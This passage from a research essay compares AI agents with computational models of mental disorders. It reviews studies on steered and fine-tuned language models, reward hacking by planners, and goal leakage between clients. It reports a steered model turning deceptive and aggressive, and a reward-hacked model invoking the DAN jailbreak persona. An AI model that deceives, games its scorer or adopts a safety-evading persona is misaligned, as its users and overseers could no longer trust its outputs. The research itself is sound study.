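Researchers can also start from a theory of mental illness, rather than from behaviour, and look for its structure inside a model. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the betting study, used the network theory of mental disorders, in which an illness is a set of symptoms that keep one another going. For instance, guilt may lead to low mood, which leads to hopelessness, which makes the guilt worse.

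Lee and colleagues trained a tool to find features for six symptoms of depression and six of mania in each of twelve models. Each model then answered the same 30 questions about its mood, guilt, attitude to risk and so on in each of 50 rounds. For each answer, they showed it only its previous answers to the other 29 questions, so it couldn't copy its last reply to the same question. They strengthened one feature while the model answered questions about the matching symptom in the first 25 rounds, then stopped strengthening it for the remaining 25.

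Strengthening one depression feature tended to activate the others, and the mania features behaved similarly. Much of this activity continued after the steering stopped. Corrective instructions, such as one to answer "in a normal and neutral way", reduced this activity less when it was spread across several features than when a comparable total came from one, and the difference was larger in larger models. Steering also affected decisions in simulated counselling and a resource-sharing game, where a model steered towards negative bias became less helpful and more aggressive and deceptive.

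But the persistence doesn't require a lasting state inside the model. Only text passes from one round to the next, so the loop must run through the model's own earlier answers. Deleting those answers would end the supposed illness at once, whereas a person's depression doesn't depend on a written record. The model was also told in the prompt that it was capable of subjective experience and asked to describe it, which encourages the model to play a character and stay in that role.

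Lee and colleagues argue that a preference for consistent text can't explain the resistance to correction. If it could, they say, answers that all express one symptom would be harder to correct than answers that mix several, because single-symptom answers are more consistent. Most of the models with fewer than 4 billion parameters showed that pattern, but larger ones showed the opposite. However, answers that express guilt, low mood and low self-esteem may portray a depressed speaker more convincingly than 30 variations on guilt, and larger models may be better at continuing that portrayal.

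This result is closer to the worry loop, in which a person comes to treat their own imagined disasters as evidence. The arbitration faults match it less well because it doesn't involve two systems competing for one action.

### Training a model to choose like a patient

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) deliberately created disorder-like behaviour in two open models. They gave the models 1,000 everyday situations per disorder, such as a party invitation, each with four possible responses. Training rewarded some copies of the models for giving the number of a response typical of depression, and other copies for one typical of paranoia, without ever requiring them to write about feelings.

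The trained models still wrote differently from one another. After training on healthy choices, Llama-3-8B was most likely to continue "I feel" with "grateful", at 40%. After training on depressed choices, its most likely words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing". The paranoid version gave threatening interpretations of ambiguous events an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the healthy version.

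Training changed how the models completed psychological sentences more than how they completed factual ones. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 1.28 and 1.43 for depression in the two models, and 2.05 and 1.57 for paranoia. These are large, but they are based on ten sentence openings of each kind, and they measure how selective the change was, not how depressed or paranoid the models became. Milano and Marocco also gave questionnaires designed for people to versions of Qwen-2.5-14B, including two controls. One control was trained to choose responses at random and the other to choose negative responses unrelated to any diagnosis.

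| What the model learned to choose | Probability of depressed answers | Probability of paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 13% | 15% |
| Depressed responses | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid responses | 23% | 92% |
| Negative responses in general | 82% | 66% |
| Random responses | 32% | 36% |

General negativity produced almost as many depressed answers as depression training did. Depression training barely raised the paranoia score, which is the evidence for a more specific effect. But the format may partly explain even this result, since the model picked from a list in both the training and the questionnaires. The sentence completions are better evidence that the change spread. A language model also wrote all the training situations, and no clinician checked them.

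Like Prasad's addicted agent, these models are solving the wrong problem, and nothing suggests that one part dominates another. Milano and Marocco didn't examine the models' internal activity. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added connections, so removing these would restore the original model exactly. The depressed tendency can therefore be separated from the rest of the model, but only because of this training method.

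## Where does the analogy between brains and trained agents fail?

The psychiatric models describe animals with evolved brains, whereas a typical trained agent is one network shaped by a single training procedure. Some differences between the two make a given hypothesis much less likely, while others hardly affect it.

### One training signal for the whole network

A rat's habits and its planning depend on different brain regions, which learn in different ways. In a typical artificial agent, training adjusts every connection to improve the same score. It doesn't reserve one part of the agent for habits and another for planning, so the agent may have no w (the weight given to planning over habit) that could be too low.

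*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain according to where its parts get their abilities. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and makes up over 90% of the brain's volume, starts out producing useless output and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains species-specific instincts. It sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem, which is why similar learning methods can produce squirrels that bury nuts and people who seek status. It can also act alone. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run, without help from the cortex.

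The division between the Learning and Steering Subsystems doesn't match the one in the mixture model. Habit and planning both belong mostly to the Learning Subsystem, whereas the mouse's escape is Pavlovian and belongs to the Steering Subsystem. In an artificial agent, the reward formula does part of the steering during training, but developers usually stop using it when training ends, so the finished agent has no separate built-in urges that could overrule what it has learned. Schulz and Dayan also note that many machine-learning methods start almost from a blank slate, which prevents Pavlovian misbehaviour but causes other problems. An over-strong Pavlovian term is therefore the fault least likely to carry over to ordinary trained agents, although an agent can still learn something similar, as the maze network did when it headed for cheese behind a wall.

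An agent would be closer to a brain if it kept learning while in use, from rewards that fixed code calculates from its sensors. So would a robot with an emergency stop that reads the sensors directly and can override the learned policy. The agent with four learners already has needs that its designers wrote into its rewards. The test of exaggerating one part's influence would also work on the other two designs.

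Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to need some built-in drives, such as curiosity early in training, but to lack the social instincts behind guilt and loyalty unless developers work out how to add them. Developers could also install drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Schulz and Dayan think a human paperclip maker would probably realise at some point that turning the universe into paperclips was a bad idea. If social instincts limit how far people pursue a goal, a machine without them may pursue one further than even the most extreme patients do.

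Parts with the same origin can still do different jobs, which is the best reply to the argument from origin. Nobody designed the maze network to handle the cheese and the corner separately, yet researchers could weaken the pull of one and strengthen the pull of the other. Language models also learn from more than one signal. Developers first train them to predict text and later reward them for good answers, so a tendency from the first stage could conflict with one from the second.

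Brains are also more complicated than the rat experiments suggest. *Developing algorithmic psychiatry via multi-level spanning computational models* (Halassa, Frank and colleagues, 2025) reports that imaging studies have not found a separate region for each mental function. Recent animal studies also show that the dopamine signal varies between targets in the striatum, which contradicts the idea that dopamine broadcasts one number to the whole region. The signal can cross the dorsal striatum in waves whose direction depends on whether the animal controls its own progress towards a reward.

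The argument from origin therefore doesn't rule out a faulty w, but anyone who proposes one has to show that the agent has two separable systems. The argument doesn't weaken the corrupted-value hypothesis, because an agent with only one learning system can still overvalue something.

A machine that behaves like a patient provides weaker evidence about the disorder than a rat that behaves the same way, because researchers can also compare the rat's anatomy and response to drugs with the patient's. Schulz and Scheuber list three things that can be compared between a machine and a patient: the information carried by the cause (for example, that one's actions make no difference), the computation that produces the symptom, and the effects of some treatments, such as exposure to a feared situation without the feared outcome. If all three match, the machine shows that the computation is enough to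 produce the symptom, but not that patients' brains perform it.

### Does a machine need shortcuts?

People rely on habits partly because planning is slow and uses up working memory. Adams and colleagues point out that some calculations are so laborious for neurons that the brain has to approximate them. An agent running on different hardware may need different approximations, or none.

A language model does nearly the same amount of calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word), whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long plan. A habitual answer therefore saves no time on any single token, so training does not favour habits for their speed.

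A network with a fixed amount of computation per decision can plan only so far ahead, however much the right answer is worth. If it can look three moves ahead and a puzzle needs six, it has to use a learned shortcut. A person could think for longer. The network's use of shortcuts should therefore depend on the length of the plan and not on the stakes, whereas the theory of control costs predicts that people use shortcuts less when the stakes are higher.

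Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, again face a trade-off between accuracy and computation. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. If a right answer is worth 1 and a low-effort answer carries a computation penalty of c, the extra effort adds 1.5c to the penalty and 0.092 to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.06.

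This is the same calculation as in the expected value of control, but the model may not perform it, since a user or developer often chooses the effort setting. GPT-5, released in 2025, sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity. The component that chose between them is an arbiter with a known location, outside both models. It may be the closest thing to w in a commercial product, and its developers could deliberately misadjust it to see what goes wrong.

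Reasoning models and people also seem to find the same questions hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models wrote more reasoning on the questions that took people longer, even after allowing for question length. But a hard problem should take almost any solver longer, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) warns that such correlations don't establish any link between the methods people and models use.

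Machines can also avoid the delay of long reasoning by trying several answers at once, which people can't do. In a theorem-proving test in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), one attempt with long reasoning solved 34.8% of the problems. Several parallel attempts without reasoning solved 36.4%, in less than a sixth of the time and with about a quarter of the tokens. This works because a program can check each proof and keep a correct one, but a trading agent has no such checker for its decisions.

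Some models deliberate more than they need to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes an experiment that penalised words such as "wait" and "hmm", making a small reasoning model less likely to write them. The model's answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter with little loss of accuracy, and failures from excessive reflection or from running out of space fell from 86% to 37%. This fits the fault in which an agent underestimates the effort that control takes, though the cause may again be training that barely penalised effort.

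Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to expect habits in a model that answers at once, but a better one in a model with a limited reasoning budget. The uncertainty theory applies to models more easily because it depends on planning errors, not delay. If each step of a written plan is right 95% of the time, a ten-step plan will be entirely right only about 60% of the time, so a memorised answer that is right 70% of the time would be the better choice.

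### Faulty by whose standard?

Jerome Wakefield's influential definition describes a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Varga (2011), in *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*, quotes its two requirements. The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from an internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function. A mechanism's natural function is an effect that helps explain, through evolution, why the mechanism exists. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

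In a trained agent, training takes the place of evolution, so a part's function is whatever effect earned it reward. Claude Opus 4.6 calculated an area of 24 cm² but wrote 48, the answer training had rewarded. By this definition, the memorised answer was performing its function and the correct calculation was interfering, although the developer and the user would say that the memorised answer interfered with the calculation.

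| Behaviour | By what training rewarded | By the developer's intent | By the user's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 writes 48 | No fault | Fault | Fault |
| An agent collects keys it can't use | No fault, since a taste for keys had helped it open chests | Fault | Fault, for anyone who wants the chests opened quickly |
| Prasad's addicted agent stays on its tile | No fault while the bonus lasts | No fault, since Prasad set out to produce addiction | Fault, for anyone who wants it to reach the goal |
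| A trading agent keeps its low-emission stocks | Unclear | Debatable, if the developer wants models to avoid harm | Fault, for a client who asked for profit |

A subsystem that the user would consider too dominant may therefore be what training selected for, and more training of the same kind would strengthen it. Silencing it could help the user but lower the training score.

Wakefield's definition has well-known problems even when applied to people. Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, object that many mental functions are by-products that evolution never selected. Agents probably have by-products too. A trading agent's tendency to copy its earlier actions may come from learning to predict text, where patterns usually continue. Nobody selected that tendency for trading shares, so it is unclear what would count as a malfunction there.

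Christopher Boorse's rival account does not depend on harm or evolutionary history. It counts people as healthy if their parts contribute to survival and reproduction as much as is typical for people of the same age, sex and race. Varga objects that no fact about nature determines the right comparison group. AI models raise the same difficulty, since GPT-4o-mini's failure to detect the switch to profit may be normal for its generation but abnormal among newer models.

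The machine case is easier in two respects. First, developers can look up what they rewarded, whereas the history of human minds is largely guesswork. Second, *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* asks whether a mind can malfunction while the brain works properly, as software can fail on sound hardware. For a computer the answer is clearly yes, because every chip can work as designed while the policy does something disastrous.

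Harm is harder to judge in a machine. *What are Mental Disorders?* notes that the amount of suffering that counts as pathological varies between periods and cultures, and it is unclear whether a machine can suffer at all. Schulz and Scheuber leave that question open. They treat a state that researchers induce in a machine as at most a model of the process involved in a disorder.

The choice of standard therefore matters much more to claims of dominance than to claims of internal conflict, because the definition of internal conflict doesn't depend on which behaviour counts as better.

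### States that a reset removes

A model's state can be stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, or in its context, the text it is working from. Starting a new conversation clears the context, so it would end the trading agents' drift but not the depressed tendencies that Milano and Marocco trained into their models. Nobody can erase John's memory of the gas fire in the same way and leave him otherwise unchanged.

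A state that disappears so easily may still merit a psychiatric comparison, because psychiatry has a precedent in amphetamine psychosis. Schulz and Scheuber recount how Connell described 42 patients in 1958 whose psychosis looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later produced it in volunteers within hours to days, and it ended within days of stopping the drug. Diagnostic manuals separate such induced states from independent disorders partly by whether the symptoms outlast the drug. Even so, amphetamine psychosis became a model of schizophrenia, because the same medicines relieved both. A state in the context may be similarly informative about a process, but it can't support a claim about a lasting trait or cure.

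The difference between brains and trained agents is less clear for agents that keep memory files, notes that an agent writes for itself and reads at every start. If a trading agent wrote "we prefer low-emission stocks" in its file, the preference would return at each start, like a chronic illness, but deleting that line would remove it.

Practice can't strengthen a habit in the weights of a model that has stopped training. After 32 steps of low-emission trading, the transcript is longer but the weights haven't changed. A trained language model can therefore at most imitate a growing habit by continuing the pattern in its context.

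Identical copies of a model help researchers establish what caused a state, but testing a thousand copies is more like testing one patient a thousand times than testing a thousand patients. The results vary because the model picks its words partly at random. To find out whether a kind of training tends to produce a fault, researchers need many separately trained models. Prasad had these for his small grid agents, but they would be very expensive for large language models. Copying also spreads any fault in the weights to every user, which fits Schulz and Dayan's warning that computers can go wrong faster and on a larger scale than people.

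### An unsettled source

The analogy also assumes that computational psychiatry is right about people. Schulz and Dayan caution that the field is "only in its earliest days" and that its foundations and future usefulness are uncertain. They set emotions aside because researchers still disagree about their status even in animals. Their argument therefore doesn't support treating a language model's "desperate" activity as distress.

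A further problem is that different models can explain the same behaviour. Kind and Dayan (2024), in *Two sub-cultures of explanatory computational psychiatry*, describe a person who learns to refuse a gamble with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $2, although it is worth $4 on average. It is true but unhelpful to say that the person has learned a negative value for the gamble, just as it explains little about a gun to say that pulling the trigger fired it. A better explanation identifies what it is about the person that leads them to learn such a value. Kind and Dayan mention three possibilities:

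- Losses feel worse than gains of the same size. If each dollar lost counts six times as much as a dollar won, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1.
- The person learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones. If they learn six times as fast, the learned value settles around (10 − 6 × 2) / 7, or about −0.29.
- The person holds too firmly to a pessimistic prior belief. If they start as if they had already lost 20 times, then after ten plays with equal wins and losses they still value the gamble at 0.

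An experimenter could distinguish the first two people by offering a choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of winning $10 or $2. This gamble has no losses, so the first person values it at $6 and takes it. The second learns a value of about (10 + 6 × 2) / 7, or $3.14, and prefers the $4. More plays of the original gamble would correct the third person's pessimism, but not the other two's.

Kind and Dayan add that such explanations require hard choices about which components to include, how finely to describe them and under what conditions the explanation applies. These choices are no easier in a neural network. In the coding model, for example, the part that reads the next task could be defined as 122 attention heads or as 250.

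Clinical studies often leave these questions open. Halassa and colleagues report that researchers mostly build successful predictive models by starting with behaviour and finding the parameters that best separate groups of patients, without drawing strong conclusions about mechanism. In chronic schizophrenia, tasks that should have revealed a fault in dopamine-based learning have repeatedly failed to show a clear one, and the results point to working memory instead. Halassa and colleagues want models that connect behaviour to brain networks, circuits and cells.

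They also raise a version of the question about compulsivity. People with delusions often jump to conclusions, either because their fast, intuitive thinking is too strong or because their slow, deliberate thinking is too weak. In a clinical trial, a therapy that encourages slow thinking reduced delusions of persecution. But more slow thinking should help in either case, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

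The formulas could still be right about machines. Even if no patient has a low w, an agent could. In that case, calling the agent compulsive would be misleading, and findings about patients would be a poor guide to its behaviour, but the model's predictions about devaluation would still be worth testing.

### Minds made of many agents

Some writers on AI alignment go further than computational psychiatry and describe the human mind as a collection of subagents with their own goals. In one version, each subagent tracks something such as hunger or social status and pushes for action when it departs from the desired level. Behaviour is then more like the result of a negotiation than the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences. Another version draws on psychotherapy and includes protective subagents that overrule ordinary planning to prevent a past disaster from recurring. For example, someone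 whose parents punished disagreement might still say yes to everything as an adult, despite knowing that refusing is now safe.

These theories describe inner conflict vividly, but they assume that subagents are separable without testing this. They also don't specify how many subagents a person has, how strongly each one influences a decision or how their demands combine, so a theorist can explain almost any behaviour by adding another subagent. Several apparent subagents may even be a single process that acts on contradictory beliefs, and nobody has proposed a clear test to tell the two apart.

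One of their ideas would be easier to test in a machine than in a person. If a mind gets more computing power, its parts may strengthen at different rates, which is the problem of relative scale again. An experimenter could give the trading agent a larger reasoning budget and see whether its written instructions gain or lose influence relative to its practised preference for low-emission stocks.

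## What would count as evidence, and which hypotheses are ready to test?

Suppose an experimenter silences whatever part of the trading agent favours low-emission stocks, and the agent sells them. That would show that the part had been in control, but not that the agent has anything in common with John. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a standard for claims that a machine shares a psychiatric process with people. It has three criteria:

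- Cause: something in the machine changed, and a known history caused the change.
- Alternatives: nothing explains the change except a process that people share.
- Correspondence: the change fits one theory of the human process and doesn't fit that theory's rivals.

### The copy that stayed behind

Researchers can test whether a particular history changed an AI agent by making two identical copies, putting one through that history, and running both many times under the same conditions. Any reliable difference between the copies comes from the history, though the comparison doesn't show which part was responsible. A doctor who suspects that a bereavement made someone depressed can't make this comparison, because there is no copy of the patient who wasn't bereaved.

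To fully meet the cause criterion, a study must also report whether the change persists after a fresh start, and whether it affects an ability (what the machine can do) or a disposition (what it does while its abilities are intact). A questionnaire score only partly meets the criterion, because a change in either ability or disposition could shift it.

Schulz and Scheuber also ask whether the machine's state came from a description, such as a sad story, from the consequences of its own actions, or from an edit to its internal activity. They cite a 2004 experiment in which Olsson and Phelps used three methods to teach people to fear a face. Some people got a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person get shocked, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly, but when it flashed by too quickly to notice,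 the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. So two states that look the same in one test can differ in another, depending on how they arose.

### A questionnaire in the training text

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", which people rate from 1 to 4. A total of 20 to 37 means little or no anxiety in a person, and 45 or more means high anxiety.

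GPT-4 averaged 30.8. When a first-person account of a trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush, came before each statement, the average rose to 67.8. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the average fell to 44.4. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written to suit chatbots, lowered the average to 35.6. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor, but they also describe their method as "taking Chat-GPT to therapy" and suggest it as a way to manage a model's emotional states.

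The obvious objection is that GPT-4 would show the same rise and fall if it were only continuing a familiar pattern from its training text. That text includes textbooks, questionnaires and accounts of trauma, and it describes how frightened people answer such questions and how they calm down. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation and consider it the most important alternative for any language model. It doesn't apply to helpless rats, because rats don't learn from text.

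They propose to measure how well the explanation works by asking other language models to forecast the result. Each forecasting model is given the text that is supposed to induce the state and a description of the measurement. It then predicts the result for a person who has read the text and, separately, for a model. At least two forecasting models should be used, none from the developer of the model under study, because a copy of that model would only be predicting itself. The researchers decide in advance how close a forecast must be to count as a match.

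If the forecasts get the direction and rough size of the change right, the experiment can't distinguish a model that has the state from one that is only continuing the text. Both would give the same answers, so the result doesn't rule out the state. If the forecasts miss a change that keeps recurring, researchers have a reason to look for its cause inside the model. This is only a lead, because a forecast can also be wrong for other reasons, such as the wording of the request.

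Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all generated answers denying knowledge of the study, yet all three predicted both the rise and the fall in scores, including their size. They were less accurate about the scores for individual texts. When Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had forecast, so they would look for an internal cause in that model. The rerun did not reproduce another effect from the original study, in which GPT-4's score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual used as a neutral comparison.

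Treatment effects have the same weakness. In 2026 Wekenborg and colleagues proposed testing psychological treatments on language models before trying them on people. In their data, a mindfulness text more than halved the models' emotion ratings even when nobody had induced an emotion. Such a pilot might still usefully predict how patients would respond, if someone checks the predictions against patients.

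Nobody has measured how often the forecast would lead researchers to dismiss a genuine state. If a model was trained on most published writing, it could lead them to dismiss nearly every result that agrees with the psychology literature.

### Told copies and characters

Forecasting models can read a story but not a change in another model's weights. For states that come from training, Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest a "told copy", which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a written account of the training in its context. A told copy of Milano and Marocco's depressed model, for example, would read the everyday situations with their depressed choices and then complete the sentence "I feel". If it also wrote "tired" and "sad", reading would have had the same effect as training. If it didn't, training did something more, provided the copy can use such a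 description in some other task, since a small model might fail to use a long account.

A told copy doesn't rule out the persona explanation, that training strengthened a character the model learned from text. The models that chased their losses at the slot machine might have been playing a desperate gambler. Schulz and Scheuber mention a reasoning model that, after researchers rewarded it for giving bad advice, began to name characters in its private reasoning. One was DAN, a persona people had used to get models to drop their safety rules. One test is to ask an unaltered copy to play the character and see whether it shows the same change. Another is to remove the internal feature that carries the character; if the change remains, the character isn't the cause.

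### What 43 studies had tested

Schulz and Scheuber then applied the three criteria to 43 studies. Eleven fully met the cause criterion and 25 partly met it. Most of those 25 studies compared the machine with an identical copy but recorded only a score or an output.

No study of a machine trained on text had tested and ruled out the extrapolation explanation, because none had used a forecast or a told copy. This is only a mild criticism, since Schulz and Scheuber have only now proposed both procedures for this purpose. It is more worrying that 13 studies contained evidence for some alternative explanation. In 12 of them, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

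Extrapolation cannot explain the results of nine studies, because either the agents had never learned from text or the experimenters changed the network's activity while giving every condition the same input. These changes are real, but nobody has yet matched them to a theory of a human disorder.

Three studies compared rival theories, and none was conclusive. The results of a study on disorganised speech in psychosis fitted neither theory alone. Chalmers and colleagues compared theories of depression but relied on counting symptoms afterwards. Schulz's experiment compared copies with and without control over their rewards but did not include a told copy.

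The audit's sample includes a preprint by Schulz, who is also an author of the audit. The authors already knew 15 of the studies and found most of the others by a systematic search. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the studies separately, using rules that Schulz and Scheuber wrote. The models put 41 of the 43 studies in the same class but agreed less about the alternatives criterion, and no human coder has checked their work. The finding that nobody ran a told copy is easy to verify, but the count of 13 studies with evidence for an alternative depends much more on judgement.

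### Devaluation for a machine

To meet the correspondence criterion, researchers have to find an experiment for which the rival theories predict different results. Schulz and Scheuber apply this to compulsivity, where it is still unsettled whether patients' goal-directed control is too weak or their habits are too strong.

In their design, an agent learns by reward to give certain responses to certain cues. Suppose answering A to a red cue earns a gold token, and answering B to a blue cue earns a silver one. One copy of the agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then makes gold tokens worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting their reward to zero in a separate phase without telling it. In the final test, the agent sees the cues again but gets no feedback, so it can't learn during the test. A goal-directed agent should stop answering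 A to the red cue.

If the agent keeps answering A, three further results should show why.

| Theory | Brief against extended training | Does the agent know which response earns which token? | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists about equally after both | Knowledge is impaired | Still persists |
| Excess habit | Persists only after extended training | Knowledge is intact | Stops answering A |

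The forecasting models might well predict the excess-habit pattern in the first two tests, because textbooks describe how habits form through long practice. A match in those tests would then be weak evidence. Silencing is more informative because it changes only the agent's network and keeps its input the same.

The categories "still persists" and "stops" are too crude. In the earlier example of the altered rats, silencing the model-free system also reduced useless presses in the rat with weak planning, though by less than in the one with strong habits. The experimenter should therefore silence the same link in a healthy copy and use that copy's score as the benchmark.

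The table also leaves out agents that know what their actions achieve but don't use that knowledge, which also seems true of some patients. Such an agent would have intact knowledge but still persist after silencing, so it would fit neither row, though another row would be easy to add. Qwen3-235B may be an example, so this case may matter most for language models.

The bigger obstacle is finding a link to silence, because current networks rarely have habit and goal-directed components that researchers can tell apart, as Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge. Bao and colleagues' agent does have separate components, but its habits never grow with practice, so comparing brief with extended training would be pointless. Instead, a language model chooses habits to suit each simulated person from a list of 571 behaviours, taken from published studies and data sets, and assigns their strengths. Researchers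 could still use the agent to check the method. One could secretly weaken the goal-directed controller or strengthen the habits, and another could try to work out which by silencing parts. If the method failed here, it would be unlikely to work on an agent without labelled parts.

### Right about the failure, wrong about the likeness

A developer may care only whether a model borrowed from computational psychiatry predicts when an agent will fail. The model could do that even if the agent's likeness to patients is superficial. For example, the same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in some electrical circuits, and engineers rely on this even though the two systems are physically different.

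Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show how to test a borrowed model on these terms in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They had people and language models play two games against a computer opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several models of human strategy to the choices, then checked which one best predicted individual choices and whether simulated players using it behaved like the real players. They note that a person and a language model may make identical choices by different reasoning, but that doesn't affect either check.

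A third check, at least as important for predicting failures, is whether the borrowed model does better than a simple model that doesn't come from psychiatry. For the trading agent, the obvious simple model is that the agent repeats what it did last time.

Psychiatric labels can get in the way here. *The Irrational Machine* names a failure "optimality compulsion" (*The Irrational Machine*, 2025), in which an agent keeps revising its plan for gains of less than 1% and puts off acting. The definition is a good one, because it relies on things an engineer can count:

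- how often the agent replans
- how little each new plan improves on the last
- how much time it spends planning compared with acting
- how much later it arrives than an agent that accepts the first adequate plan

To fix this, the agent should switch plans only when the saving passes a set threshold, such as 1% or 2% of the total cost. Calling the problem "compulsion" adds nothing and could mislead, since people with compulsive symptoms tend to plan too little.

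The three experiments proposed below are based on the formal models of control, and existing studies have carried out parts of each. The experiments would test whether the borrowed models predict an agent's failures, but none would show that the agent has a human disorder.

### Proposal 1: strengthen the planner but not its values

The first proposal tests a worry about relative scale, that one part of an agent may become too strong for another. Many agents combine a planner, which generates possible plans, with a value estimator, which scores them. The experimenter keeps the estimator fixed and lets the planner consider more and more plans. If this worry is right, true performance will rise at first and then fall beyond some threshold, while the estimated value keeps rising.

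For example, suppose the true value of an ordinary plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the estimator scores these plans correctly. One plan in a hundred is a dud, worth 0 but scored 2. The agent always takes the highest-scoring plan.

| Plans considered | Average estimated value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |

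With ten plans, the agent usually finds a good one and considers a dud less than 10% of the time. With a hundred, it considers at least one dud 63% of the time, and then always chooses one. If a better estimator overrated only one plan in 10,000, the peak would come at about 100 plans instead of 10. The threshold should therefore rise as the estimator improves, and an experimenter can predict roughly where it will be by first measuring how often the estimator is badly wrong.

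Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this peak the hacking threshold. They prove that when a system uses an imperfect score to pick the best of n answers, the true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. Only a rise followed by a fall fits the prediction.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) is the closest existing test, and it used simulated robots. The planner tried 256 variations on a policy copied from earlier behaviour. A scorer trained on preferences from people or a program rated each variation, and "harder" search gave more weight to the highest-rated ones. On a running task, harder search cut the true score from 480 to 262.

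The main rival explanation is that harder search can do damage even with correct values, for instance because the planner looks only a short way ahead. The control replaces the learned scorer with a perfect one that uses the true reward. With the perfect scorer, harder search raised the score on a running task from 884 to 980. On a hopping task it lowered the score from 575 to 396, a larger drop than with the learned scorer, so the hopping result doesn't support the prediction.

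Evidence for the rising estimate is mixed. In a task where the robot had to open a drawer, the estimate rose sharply as true performance fell, but only when a program had supplied the preferences. When people supplied them, the estimate fell too. In *VPFlow* (2026), a study of planning with learned models, success peaked and then declined on some data sets while the planner's expected advantage kept growing. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026), on choosing teams in an online battle game, found that the estimator's errors made the search miss some good moves but did not make it overconfident. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces a similar problem in language models to overestimation, which occurs because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

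Bakshi and Bose also found signs that the threshold depends on the estimator. Harder search made the robot worse at opening the drawer when the estimator had learned from 500 comparisons, but better when it had learned from 2,000. On a plate-sliding task, even 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while on a window-opening task search was useful however few comparisons there were.

Ordinary tests of the scorer give little warning of failure. The scorer trained on people's preferences about the drawer agreed with them on 97% of new comparisons, yet the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs with hard search. The copied policy opened it in all 10 runs without any search. Bakshi and Bose trace the problem to pairs that people couldn't tell apart, which the planner needed to rank.

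Goodhart's law already predicts a threshold, so finding one would give little support to computational psychiatry. Under Daw, Niv and Dayan's more specific uncertainty theory, an agent should rely less on a system whose estimates are less certain. The safest remedy Bakshi and Bose tested works similarly. It measures how well the scorer ranks the planner's own proposals and searches less when the ranking is poor. On the drawer and plate tasks, it kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's score. The theory also implies that an agent can go wrong by misjudging its own uncertainty. This happened when Bakshi and Bose estimated the error from the disagreement among five scorers. Their estimate was up to 2.8 times too small, because scorers trained on the same data make the same mistakes.

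The prediction would fail if true performance kept rising well past the calculated threshold, or if it fell just as much with a perfect scorer. If true and estimated value fell together, the agent would have a different fault from the one in the example. This experiment is ready to run on any agent whose planner and estimator are separate.

### Proposal 2: set two located goals against each other

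Testing for internal conflict requires two goals that a researcher can find and silence separately. Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, come close to providing them. They had the language model OLMo-3-7B advise two clients in the same conversation who had opposite aims, such as cash within 30 days and long-term growth. In 22% of decisions, the model departed from the aim of the client it was serving, although it had followed that aim when it served the client alone.

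Gupta and colleagues found where the model stored each client's goal in its internal record of the conversation. Erasing the other client's goal from the middle layers about doubled the odds of the model choosing the current client's option over the other client's. This corrected 23 of 166 wrong decisions and made none of the right ones wrong. Erasing the same amount of the other client's text from outside the goal had less effect. Erasing the current client's own goal from a smaller set of locations lowered the odds of choosing that client's option by about 40%.

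This shows that both goals influence the choice, but not that they conflict in the sense defined earlier. The model always gave its most probable answer, so its choices couldn't vary between runs, and Gupta and colleagues didn't measure hesitation. The proposed test would repeat the experiment on a model that reasons in writing, with the usual randomness switched on, and use the length of its reasoning to measure hesitation. If the goals conflict, opposing them should make choices more variable and reasoning longer, and silencing either goal should remove both effects.

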